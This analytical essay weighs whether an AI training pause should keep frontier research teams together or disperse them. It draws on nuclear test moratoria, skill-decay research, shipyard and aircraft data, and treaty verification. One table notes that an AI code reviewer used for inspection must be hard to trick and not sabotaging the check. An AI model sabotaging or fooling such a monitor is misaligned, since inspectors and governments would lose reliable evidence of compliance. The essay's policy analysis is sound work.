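President Clinton promised similar safeguards in 1995, a year before the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. They included a programme to maintain the weapons without testing them, laboratories good enough to attract and retain scientists, and a basic ability to resume tests if the treaty no longer bound the country. The Senate voted against ratification in 1999, but the laboratories remained.

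Critics thought such safeguards preserved the capability that the treaties were meant to limit. India objected during the 1996 negotiations that the nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons without explosions. A laboratory that stays ready may also press to resume its old work. Weapons establishments pushed hard for new tests from the start of the 1958 moratorium, according to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*, and in July 1961 Khrushchev told an American envoy that Soviet scientists were demanding them.

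Readiness can also make it harder for politicians to wait. In March 1961 Harold Brown, then director of Livermore, wanted to cut the time needed to resume testing from about six months to two. According to Ogle, one reason was that officials could then no longer use a long lead time as an excuse to delay the decision.

On the other hand, the 1963 treaty might have failed without the safeguards, given how firmly the Joint Chiefs insisted on them. Governments negotiating an AI pause should expect their own security officials to ask for similar safeguards, and keeping a team intact is the obvious one.

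### Warning, deterrence and lawful resumption

A fast restart gives the other parties less warning of a breach, but if they can restart quickly too, the violator has less to gain. The economist Thomas Schelling did much to develop this second argument. His *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) described a new approach to arms control, which took deterrence as the foundation of security and tried to strengthen it.

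In a 1962 essay, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, Schelling applied the idea to a world without weapons. Disarmed countries would still know how to rearm, so a crisis could turn into a race to rearm. The danger would depend on how much a country gained by starting early. If its rivals could catch up before the head start became decisive, it would have little reason to start. Otherwise, the faster country might be tempted, and the slower one might start early out of fear.

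For a training pause, the head start is roughly:

violator's lead = time until the others notice + (their restart time − the violator's restart time)

This assumes that the parties begin level and work at the same speed after restarting. If the others take two months to notice the violation, and restart times are those in the table for chips that stand ready, the violator's lead is two months whether every party has kept its teams together or every party has let them disperse. The lead grows to ten months if only the violator has an intact team. Stability therefore depends more on the parties following the same staffing policy than on which policy they choose.

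The United States would probably start ahead of China. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries could restart equally fast, an American violator would add that lead to the head start it gained by restarting first, while a Chinese violator would first have to close the gap. China might reasonably ask to be able to restart faster than the United States, which would be unlikely to agree.

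Something like this happened in 1961. The United States was ready to test underground. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its Nevada site allowed a quick start, but only at low yields. The Soviet Union was ready for very large tests in the atmosphere. On September 3, Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone. Khrushchev rejected this "dishonest deal" because the West could keep improving its weapons through underground tests, which it had been preparing to do.

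American readiness had not deterred the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear testing either. That doesn't refute Schelling, because the United States was still months away from being able to match the large Soviet atmospheric tests.

The argument has a more serious weakness for AI. Schelling wrote about weapons, which threaten a country's enemies. MIRI's drafters fear AI systems that nobody could control, and if they are right, a country that answered a violation by restarting its own training would add a second dangerous project to the first. The threat to restart might still deter a government seeking military or economic advantage, but it would do little to deter one convinced it was about to win.

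A fast, lawful restart would help if the parties ended the pause by agreement, or if they faced a country that never joined. France tested four times during the nuclear testing moratorium, and the Soviet negotiator warned that more French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

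An intact team might also restart more carefully. In September 1961, officials gave the date priority over the measurements because they were in a hurry and not fully prepared. An AI company that was similarly rushed and unprepared could cut short its safety tests.

### A breakout time of two to three years

In September 2026 an online essay proposed setting the limits of a pause by breakout time, as in the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. The AI limits would keep a skilled team with ample resources at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, defined as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to help people carry out biological attacks. The margin is wide so that even a bad estimate would leave a year to react.

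Going by the proposal's own figures, this would be hard to achieve. Its author believed that, at the current rate, AI was one to two years from fully autonomous self-improvement, and suggested destroying the weights of the strongest models. But openly available models, which nobody could recall, were six to eight months behind. Destroying the leading weights would therefore add at most six to eight months, for a total of 18 to 32 months. If the total were 18 months, limits on chips would have to slow the work by a quarter to extend it to two years, and by half to extend it to three.

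It makes sense to set a limit on the assumption that a skilled team is available, because a violator would use the best people it could find. If chip limits and the destruction of weights could hold such a team back for two or three years, governments could keep teams together and still meet the target. If those measures fell short, dispersal might add some time. In the example with chips ready, it added eight months, a third of a two-year breakout time, but that extra time would shrink as AI systems took over more of the research.

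The estimate would also be much less reliable than estimates of how quickly Iran could build a bomb. Each kilogram of enriched uranium takes about the same work as the last, so inspectors could count centrifuges and calculate how long a bomb would take. AI progress may speed up as models help to build their successors, and nobody has observed how fast it goes near the limit. A verification authority could time a team's rehearsals on small, permitted training runs, but rehearsing would keep the team in practice.

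## How quickly skill fades after a team breaks up

During a pause nobody would practise large training runs, so individual skills would decay whether people stayed with their old colleagues or left. Evidence that people forget therefore does not by itself show that dispersal works. Dispersal would also cause organisational forgetting, a decline in what the organisation as a whole can do. This can happen even when no individual forgets anything, because people leave and their replacements know less.

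### What people lose without practice

The best-known estimate of how much skill individuals lose is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. It pooled 189 results from 53 articles that measured performance before and after a period without practice, according to Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023). People tested within a day had lost almost nothing. After more than a year, the loss was about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), enough to take an average performer down to about the level of the weakest tenth at the end of training.

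That last figure rests on very little data. Only three results covered more than a year, and their average was 1.27, according to a table in Tatel's dissertation. About half of all the results covered a week or less. The losses also didn't grow steadily with time. They averaged about 1.0 after one to seven days but 0.65 after one to three months. Skills presumably don't recover through longer disuse, so the studies must have differed in other ways, such as the tasks they used.

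Mental tasks decayed by 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2013), which covered only skills relevant to organisations, also found that mental tasks decayed more. It found smaller losses, about 0.7 after three to six months, and had no results beyond that. It also found that complex tasks mostly decayed less than simple ones. For example, tasks performed under changing conditions lost 0.20, compared with 0.61 under stable conditions.

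How quickly frontier AI skills would fade is unclear. Diagnosing a failing training run is almost entirely mental, which suggests faster decay, but it is also complex and somewhat different each time, which suggests slower decay. Most people in these studies had learned their skill recently. An engineer with ten years' experience would probably forget more slowly, though the meta-analyses don't test this.

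Tatel's own analysis is much larger, with 457 sources. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when tested on accuracy, and after 13 months when tested on speed. The analysis covers only skills that involve physical movement, so these estimates don't describe mental work such as AI research.

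When work restarts, how quickly people relearn may matter more than how much they have lost. In some of the earliest experiments, psychologists taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and started again. They were worse at first than just before the break, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. One of them, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days.

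Doctors who leave clinical work to do research are a closer parallel to AI researchers who spend a pause on other work. Tatel cites a study of trainee doctors who returned to hospital after such a period. The trainees and their supervisors felt that the trainees had become less proficient at complex technical skills such as surgery. These are opinions, and we don't know from the study how long the trainees took to regain their proficiency.

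### What organisations lose

Economists usually describe organisational forgetting with a simple model:

know-how this month = retained share × know-how last month + new experience

New experience normally means output, such as planes completed. If the retained share is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, so an old project counts as much as a recent one. If it is 0.96, the organisation loses 4% of its know-how each month and has to keep producing to stay level.

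Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this version of the model in 1990 to study American shipyards that mass-produced cargo vessels called Liberty ships during the Second World War. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes the economist César Hidalgo, they concluded that know-how decayed by 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would have kept 3% to 14% of its know-how after a year.

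That estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new dataset from National Archives records and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. The resulting rates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". The blog post instead gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month and says a yard would lose half its know-how in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% the yard would lose less than a third.

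The other well-known estimate concerns the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) used labour figures for nearly all of the 250 planes Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first took, but then the hours began to rise. A model with only learning cannot explain this rise. One that allows for forgetting fits well, because Lockheed's output varied between four and 42 planes a year and the company lost experience when it slowed down. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, which leaves 61% after a year.

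Benkard warned that this did not measure how fast individuals forget. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. Its union contract also let senior workers move into better jobs, or displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people in unfamiliar positions. A frontier AI company that kept its staff on full pay would have much less of this upheaval.

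Other economists think Benkard overestimated forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations work at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and knew what else could slow an assembly line. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that they added strikes and parts shortages to the model. They also added grounded aircraft, because airlines sometimes took replacement parts from unfinished planes. With these included, forgetting played a much smaller role in the L-1011's rising costs. However, they had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a proxy.

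Their evidence from strikes bears more directly on a pause. At both manufacturers, costs rose slightly around a strike and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept working on the line, so the organisation still had the know-how to build planes when the workers came back. Strikes are much shorter than the pauses MIRI has in mind, but this evidence suggests that a team can stop work and lose little if the same people return to the same jobs.

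To compare the two staffing policies, we need to know how much of an organization's forgetting comes from people leaving. David and Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effect of turnover from the decay of individual skill. Turnover caused twice as much forgetting. If that ratio held for AI, keeping a team together would prevent about two-thirds of the loss. Ambulance crews have little in common with AI researchers, but most other studies cannot separate the two causes.

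### A one-year pause and a five-year pause

We can put these estimates together in an example. Suppose a team has been working steadily for long enough that each month's new experience just replaces what it forgets. Take Benkard's retained share of 0.96 a month. If the team then stops all relevant work:

know-how after n months = 0.96^n × know-how at the start

Benkard also estimated how know-how affects the labour needed for each plane:

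labour per plane = constant × know-how^(−0.63)

With this exponent, halving a company's know-how raises the labour it needs by about 55%. The table applies both formulas to three versions of a pause.

| During the pause | Know-how left after 1 year | After 5 years | Labour needed after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant work, usual rate of departures | 61% | 9% | 1.4 times | 4.7 times |
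| No relevant work, nobody leaves | 85% | 44% | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Related work, usual rate of departures | 88% | 73% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

The middle row uses David and Brachet's ratio, so the team forgets only a third as much as usual. The last row uses another of Benkard's results. Lockheed built two main versions of the L-1011, and experience with one counted for only about 70% as much when workers built the other. The row therefore assumes that permitted AI work would build frontier know-how at 70% of the former rate. That is probably generous, because the two versions were very similar and came off the same production line.

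None of these numbers was measured on AI teams, and they probably overstate the loss even for aircraft if Kleiner and colleagues are right. If the loss were 1% a month instead of 4%, a team in the first row would still have 89% of its know-how after a one-year pause and would need 8% more labour. After five years, it would have 55% and need 46% more labour. Dispersal would then be a weak safeguard against a well-funded team.

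On the other hand, the first row may understate the effect of dispersal in the first year. Lockheed's workers left gradually, but if a government closed a frontier team, most of its members could be gone within weeks, and the organisation would lose most of its routines at once. Some of that loss would be reversible, since former members can come back. Benkard suggested that a company facing layoffs might benefit from arranging in advance to rehire the workers later.

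The model also doesn't estimate how long recovery takes. A team that needs 1.4 times as much labour on its first day back should improve quickly, because recent experience matters most. Building an airliner to a fixed design is also more repetitive than developing a new AI model, so we have to look at design teams for evidence about that kind of work.

### Bomb makers and submarine designers

Within about a year of the end of the Second World War, the technical staff at Los Alamos fell from 3,000 to roughly 1,000, as scientists returned to universities and soldiers went home. Norris Bradbury, the new director, had to recruit without knowing whether Congress would keep the laboratory open. The people who knew how to assemble bombs were among those who left, and the Army had to train new crews. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, visited in early 1947 and later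 recalled finding only one bomb that was probably operable.

The laboratory recovered fairly quickly. In the spring of 1948 it tested three bombs of improved design in the Pacific, and all three worked. Some of the leading wartime physicists had come back as consultants, so the break was never complete. Departures were also not the only cause of the small stockpile, because the country was short of plutonium and other components. Still, the laboratory lost about two-thirds of its staff and was producing better weapons less than three years after the war. That is evidence against expecting the dispersal of an AI team to gain a government a decade.

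Britain had a worse experience with submarines. It designed the Vanguard class in the 1980s and did not order the next class, Astute, until 1997. In between, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness lost well over half of its workforce. In 2003 the government turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, for experienced staff. By late 2009 the Astute programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over budget. Lost skill was only one cause. The Ministry of Defence had also handed much of the responsibility for the design to a contractor with little experience of the role, and the yard was using new design software. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay was due to the gap in design work.

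The United States saw Britain's trouble and worried about a gap of its own. John Schank and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, studied the problem for the US Navy in *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007). The Navy could let the design workforce shrink to fit the available work and rebuild it for the next submarine, or it could pay for more designers than it needed at the time. Rebuilding is slow because experienced designers can train only so many recruits at once, and recruits are less productive at first. RAND concluded that keeping some surplus designers would be cheaper. It also suggested starting the next submarine early and spreading the design work over more years.

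This is the nearest thing to a published cost comparison of the two policies for frontier AI teams, but it is a forecast from a model, not a measured result. It also assumes that planners know roughly when they will need the next submarine. A government that keeps an AI team together for a pause of unknown length might pay for surplus staff for decades, and AI researchers cost far more than naval designers. The Navy also wanted to restart quickly, whereas a treaty's drafters might choose dispersal because rebuilding a team adds cost and delay.

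The best-known case of a lost process is that of Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 nuclear warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and found that it could no longer make the material. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. That agency spent $23 million looking for a substitute and another $69 million restarting Fogbank production. The first refurbished warhead was about a year late.

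The engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the product still failed. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and that modern methods removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors about it. Keeping the old team in work would have helped, because it would have gone on using the same ingredients. Keeping it together on full pay with nothing to do might not have helped, even though people usually tell this story as a warning about losing staff.

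### How far this applies to AI

The closest match to Fogbank in AI would be a training run that works for reasons its designers don't understand. For instance, a team might unknowingly depend on a quirk in how its software shuffles the data. But AI companies have a great advantage over Y-12, because a saved copy of the code and data includes the quirk even if nobody has noticed it. Code and logs also preserve more of the work than a shipyard's drawings do.

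That advantage lasts only as long as the saved code still runs. Training software relies on particular chips, drivers and libraries, which other people keep changing. After five years, a team might have to choose between old hardware that is wearing out and new hardware on which its code behaves differently. Someone could keep a small test run working throughout the pause to catch such problems early, if the treaty allowed it. This would require people who knew the system well, but not a whole frontier team.

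The evidence from other fields probably exaggerates skill decay for another reason. In normal times, someone who leaves frontier AI for two years falls behind mainly because the field has advanced. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, methods after two years would need only about a ninth of the computation to get the same result. A pause that also restricted research would slow this progress. People who had spent two years elsewhere would have forgotten some things, but what they remembered would still be useful.

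Permitted work would keep producing better tools during a pause, and existing AI systems might change how researchers work even if nobody trained better ones. A pre-training specialist who spent two years at a bank might come back to unfamiliar software. A team that stayed together and spent those years serving models to customers would know the software but would be just as out of practice at large training runs.

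For work on large runs, keeping a team together may protect less than the table suggests. The team would still know whose judgement to trust, but that trust would rest on old results. The strongest reason to expect lasting damage from dispersal is that colleagues might never reassemble, because they had retired, moved abroad or found work they preferred. This becomes more likely the longer the pause lasts. Whether they return depends more on their careers than on their memories, and we can't use the laboratory studies of forgetting or the aircraft data to estimate how many would.

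## Whether an intact team is easier to monitor

A government might keep a team together so that inspectors knew where to find it, even if officials doubted that dispersal would erode much skill. To check compliance, the verification authority has to know who the researchers are, where they work and what they are doing, and it has to hear about a breach soon after it happens. An intact team makes all of this easier. Its members are on one payroll, work in one place and keep their code in one company's repositories, which record who changed what. Inspectors know the managers and can hold them responsible. A forbidden project would also stay secret only if every colleague who noticed it kept quiet, and many of them would understand what they were seeing.

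If 500 researchers dispersed to 200 employers, inspectors would have to negotiate access to 200 workplaces, perhaps in a dozen countries. Most of those employers would have no other reason to let them in. A researcher who did forbidden work at a bank might have no colleagues who could recognise it.

### What inspectors could check at a declared organisation

Scher's paper on verification lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on AI research. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to the verification authority and accepted monitoring, and eight are for detecting or deterring covert projects. Another five cover the use of declared chips, and three try to stop dangerous models, methods and data from being developed or spreading. Inspectors therefore have more options when there is an organisation to inspect, although the count says nothing about how well the options work.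 These six bear most directly on a research team:

| Measure | What inspectors would observe | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Code, and perhaps experiment logs and documents, which an AI system screens for forbidden research | Tools that scan code for bugs and security flaws | Inspectors must confirm that every review happens and that the AI reviewer is competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check |
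| Embedded auditors | Daily work, through full-time inspectors on site | Resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 | Harder to introduce than record-keeping, and probably less welcome |
| Signed attestations | Regular statements by five or more employees from different divisions that no forbidden research is under way or planned | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which executives personally certify company accounts | Ineffective against a highly competent adversary |
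| Record-keeping | Meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, on request | Declarations and facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Weaker evidence than auditors provide |
| Pre-registration | Research plans, before work begins | Ethics review of studies on people, and registration of clinical trials | Nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to |
| Controlled workplaces | Network activity, entry logs and work devices, in secure rooms without personal devices | Companies' checks for employees with a secret second job | None given, but the lowest priority of the twelve |

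Scher ranks each group by informally weighing benefits against drawbacks, and puts code review first and auditors second. An automated reviewer could read everything and report to a human inspector only that some code appears to break the rules, without revealing how the rest works. Attestations take little effort, but they mainly help with organisations that already intend to comply. Pre-registration mostly prevents accidents, but it also makes it harder for a team to call an unregistered experiment a misunderstanding.

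These measures would probably work better together. An auditor who has read the registered plans knows roughly what code to expect and can ask about an experiment that isn't in the plans. This comparison needs people who see the same team week after week, which is hard to arrange for researchers in 200 different jobs.

The power-plant precedent is weaker than it looks, because American resident inspectors work for the same government that licenses the plant and aren't there to catch that government cheating. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China supply the auditors for selected high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations. A Chinese official might then be stationed at OpenAI and an American one at DeepSeek.

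### What remains when people scatter

Governments can use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to monitor researchers whether or not the researchers share an employer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six possible layers of verification: three that monitor chips, and these three, which depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. These three need no new technology, so governments could start using them at short notice, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear.

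Scher suggests a whistleblower programme modelled on the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals and read published research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does for nuclear science. Inspectors could interview researchers about what they have worked on since the restrictions began.

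How much a whistleblower programme adds depends on how many people know about a breach. If n people know, and each independently has a chance p of reporting it within a year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a group of 200 would produce at least one report 87% of the time, but a group of 20 only 18% of the time. The chances are not actually independent, because colleagues may share a loyalty or fear the same boss. Baker and colleagues counted the "core contributors" credited on three models and found 85 for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. Frontier projects have therefore had many potential witnesses, but there will be fewer as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain as leaders, data-centre staff and overseers. They also suggest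 requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it.

These methods also work better on an intact team. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told inspectors, and having inspectors meet employees regularly in person. These proposals need an employer that makes declarations and lets inspectors in. Some of Scher's measures for organisations, such as monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk researchers, could follow individuals to new jobs, but each new employer would have to accept them. Keeping a team together therefore gives inspectors the extra measures in the table while leaving all the others available.

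### When permitted work looks like forbidden work

An auditor who watches a researcher all day may still not know whether the work is legal, because fine-tuning a model to test whether it could help build a weapon uses much the same code as fine-tuning it to make it more capable. Scher and colleagues would leave such cases to their treaty's technical body, which could revise what is allowed as the field changes.

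*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of 24 military technologies, found that the harder it is to tell military from civilian uses, the more inspection an agreement needs. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites to verify a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits on missiles.

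Governments could try to separate permitted AI work from forbidden work in a similar way. For example, if an intact team's official job involved no training, any new training code would be grounds for an investigation. An idle team would be even easier to check. But the work that is easiest to distinguish from frontier training also does the least to keep people in practice, so governments would have to trade off easy monitoring against a quick restart.

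The ambiguity remains if the team disperses. A former frontier researcher who builds models for a drug company may write code that looks just as suspicious, with no auditor there to read it.

### Teams that nobody has declared

Inspectors learn nothing directly about unknown teams by watching a known one. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying research limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion about chips in *How to Catch a GPU*. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored sites compliant, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden sites. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden sites becomes infeasible first, partly because smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

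A survey of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips by Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million to an owner but located the facilities holding only 15% of the total. The survey used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and spies should do better.

An intact team can still help inspectors find covert projects, because those projects need staff. As long as experienced researchers are scarce, a project that cannot recruit from known teams has to settle for less experienced people. If someone leaves a known team and nobody can say where they went, inspectors have a lead. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher co-wrote both.

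Suppose a team of 500 loses 10% of its members a year, or about four a month. Inspectors could follow up each departure with a few questions. If ten people left in one month, six of them from the pre-training group, and three could not be found, inspectors would notice at once. If the same 500 people were spread over 200 employers, each employer would have two or three of them. An employer would see at most a couple of departures and have no reason to connect them with any others.

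This warning works only if inspectors hear about departures quickly, and it gives no sign of a project whose staff never belonged to a known team. It also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because an unknown project could then need fewer people, and the loss of five people from a team of 500 could easily pass for normal turnover. Even so, it gives inspectors some information about unknown projects, which they would largely lose if the team dispersed.

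### When a government sides with its own team

If a team's own government is responsible for a breach, staff may regard silence as their duty. One loyal, well-organised team may then be harder to get information from than 500 people with different employers and grievances. Scher and colleagues would allow a researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but an official's presence might also discourage the researcher from reporting anything.

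According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Both came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA, too, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. Whistleblowers and spies may therefore matter more than auditors when a government is hostile, and they are available whether AI teams stay together or disperse.

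One reply is that a government protecting a known team has to obstruct inspectors at a known place, where the other parties will soon notice. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. If the team had scattered, inspectors might not realise that anyone was obstructing them.

But a government that obstructs inspectors may not be cheating. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. American officials took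 the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

### Inspection and trade secrets

Coe and Vaynman think this conflict explains much of why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country in a war or an arms race. They set this out in a model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving out a discount for delay, monitoring deters cheating if:

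[λ + (1 − λ) × τ] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone finds out. τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheater loses once the others know. G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

The condition sets a minimum for τ. There is also a maximum, because an inspecting state that learned too much from inspections would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

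The minimum matters when choosing between the two staffing policies because an intact team could probably succeed faster. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100, S is 40 and k is 5. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch it at least 22% of the time. If keeping the team together raises that chance to 40% and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 79%. An intact team may therefore leave the other parties less secure even if it is easier to monitor, because they have to catch a secret effort much more often.

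The maximum is likely to be low in a frontier laboratory. Its training code contains methods that rivals would pay a great deal for, its research plans show which ideas it thinks are promising, and its meeting notes record what failed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that even monitoring a data centre could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Auditors who talked to the staff would presumably learn more. These secrets would still be valuable during a pause, because a country that had learned its rival's methods would have a shorter breakout time.

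Inspections can also expose weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed them partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it didn't want France to find out. An AI company that had fallen behind its competitors might have a similar reason to keep auditors away.

Arms control negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while revealing less. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Automated code review could also check compliance without exposing other details. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements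 About AI Development*, suggest that rival states might jointly build an AI system that both trust to examine sensitive material and report only the result. Its owners could wipe its memory afterwards, unlike a human auditor's.

Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side can check what the inspectors kept. It is still conjecture whether this is achievable against a determined state. Daley also expects better analysis to make the problem worse in one respect, because if AI can infer more from each piece of data, the inspected side will want to hand over less and the inspecting side will demand more access to compensate.

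Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. Agreements to control a technology have almost never emerged when it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces and its military uses look like civilian ones. They expect AI to be such a technology and efforts to control it to face insurmountable problems. However, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals who expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

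The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but states accepted intrusive inspections because a nuclear plant is fairly isolated and inspecting it reveals little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. Governments could try to isolate an intact team similarly, by moving it to a separate site with no military work and few commercial secrets. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations for the same reason. If the team dispersed, inspectors would have to follow its members into banks, hospitals and defence contractors, which all have secrets unrelated to training AI.

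## What people carry to new employers when a team disperses

When a frontier team breaks up, inspectors lose track of some of its members. How much this matters depends on what those people can do for their next employers.

A researcher may leave with a specific method, such as a way to keep training stable in low-precision arithmetic. They can explain it to new colleagues in an afternoon, and the employer can then use it without them. General skill, such as a feel for which experiments are worth running, stays with the person and takes years to teach. Researchers also know who is good at what and who might agree to join them, and someone with enough of these contacts can rebuild a team.

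Trade-secret law gives a company some protection for its methods, but courts generally treat an employee's general skill as the employee's own. People who leave also keep their knowledge of whom they worked with.

### One leaver and a whole group

Suppose a covert project needs people from five specialities: data, pre-training methods, software that links the chips, hardware faults and post-training. If former frontier staff are divided equally among these specialities, five recruits chosen at random would cover all of them only about 4% of the time. The project would need ten random recruits for a roughly even chance. A recruiter who knew the old team could approach one person from each speciality.

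These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why contacts may be worth more than any single method. A group that leaves together has already solved the recruiting problem. It also keeps its shared routines, as the star analysts did when they moved with their colleagues. Someone who leaves alone usually brings much less, unless the new employer lacks only that person's speciality.

### Chemists who fled and mathematicians who emigrated

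Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied chemists who moved to the United States after the Nazi government drove them out of their posts. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists.

In a 2013 draft, Moser and colleagues counted 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, of whom 93 lost their posts and 26 went on to work in the United States. Only 13 of the 26 held American patents. The study treated the 60 fields covered by those patents as émigré fields and compared them with the other 106.

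The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and colleagues predicted where the émigrés would be active from the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. This gave a larger increase, 71%. They suggest that the simple comparison understated the émigrés' effect because antisemitism had kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. But the estimate shrank noticeably when the researchers allowed for trends that had begun before the émigrés arrived.

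The increase came from newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields, and not from higher productivity among Americans who already worked in them. The émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s. If AI researchers had the same effect, dispersal could increase the number of people with frontier skills, though over years rather than months. But the émigré chemists could teach and publish freely. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid both for restricted research, so a former frontier researcher could train successors only in secret.

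The collapse of the Soviet Union had a different result. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated after the collapse, 336 of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different areas during decades of isolation, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet research to those whose work did not.

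Soviet mathematical knowledge clearly spread to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers from before the collapse gained 40% in citation share relative to the earlier trend, although English translations of many had been available for years. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until he asked a Soviet visitor whose community had worked extensively on such problems. We can't attribute all of this to emigration, because mathematicians who stayed behind could also now write, telephone and travel.

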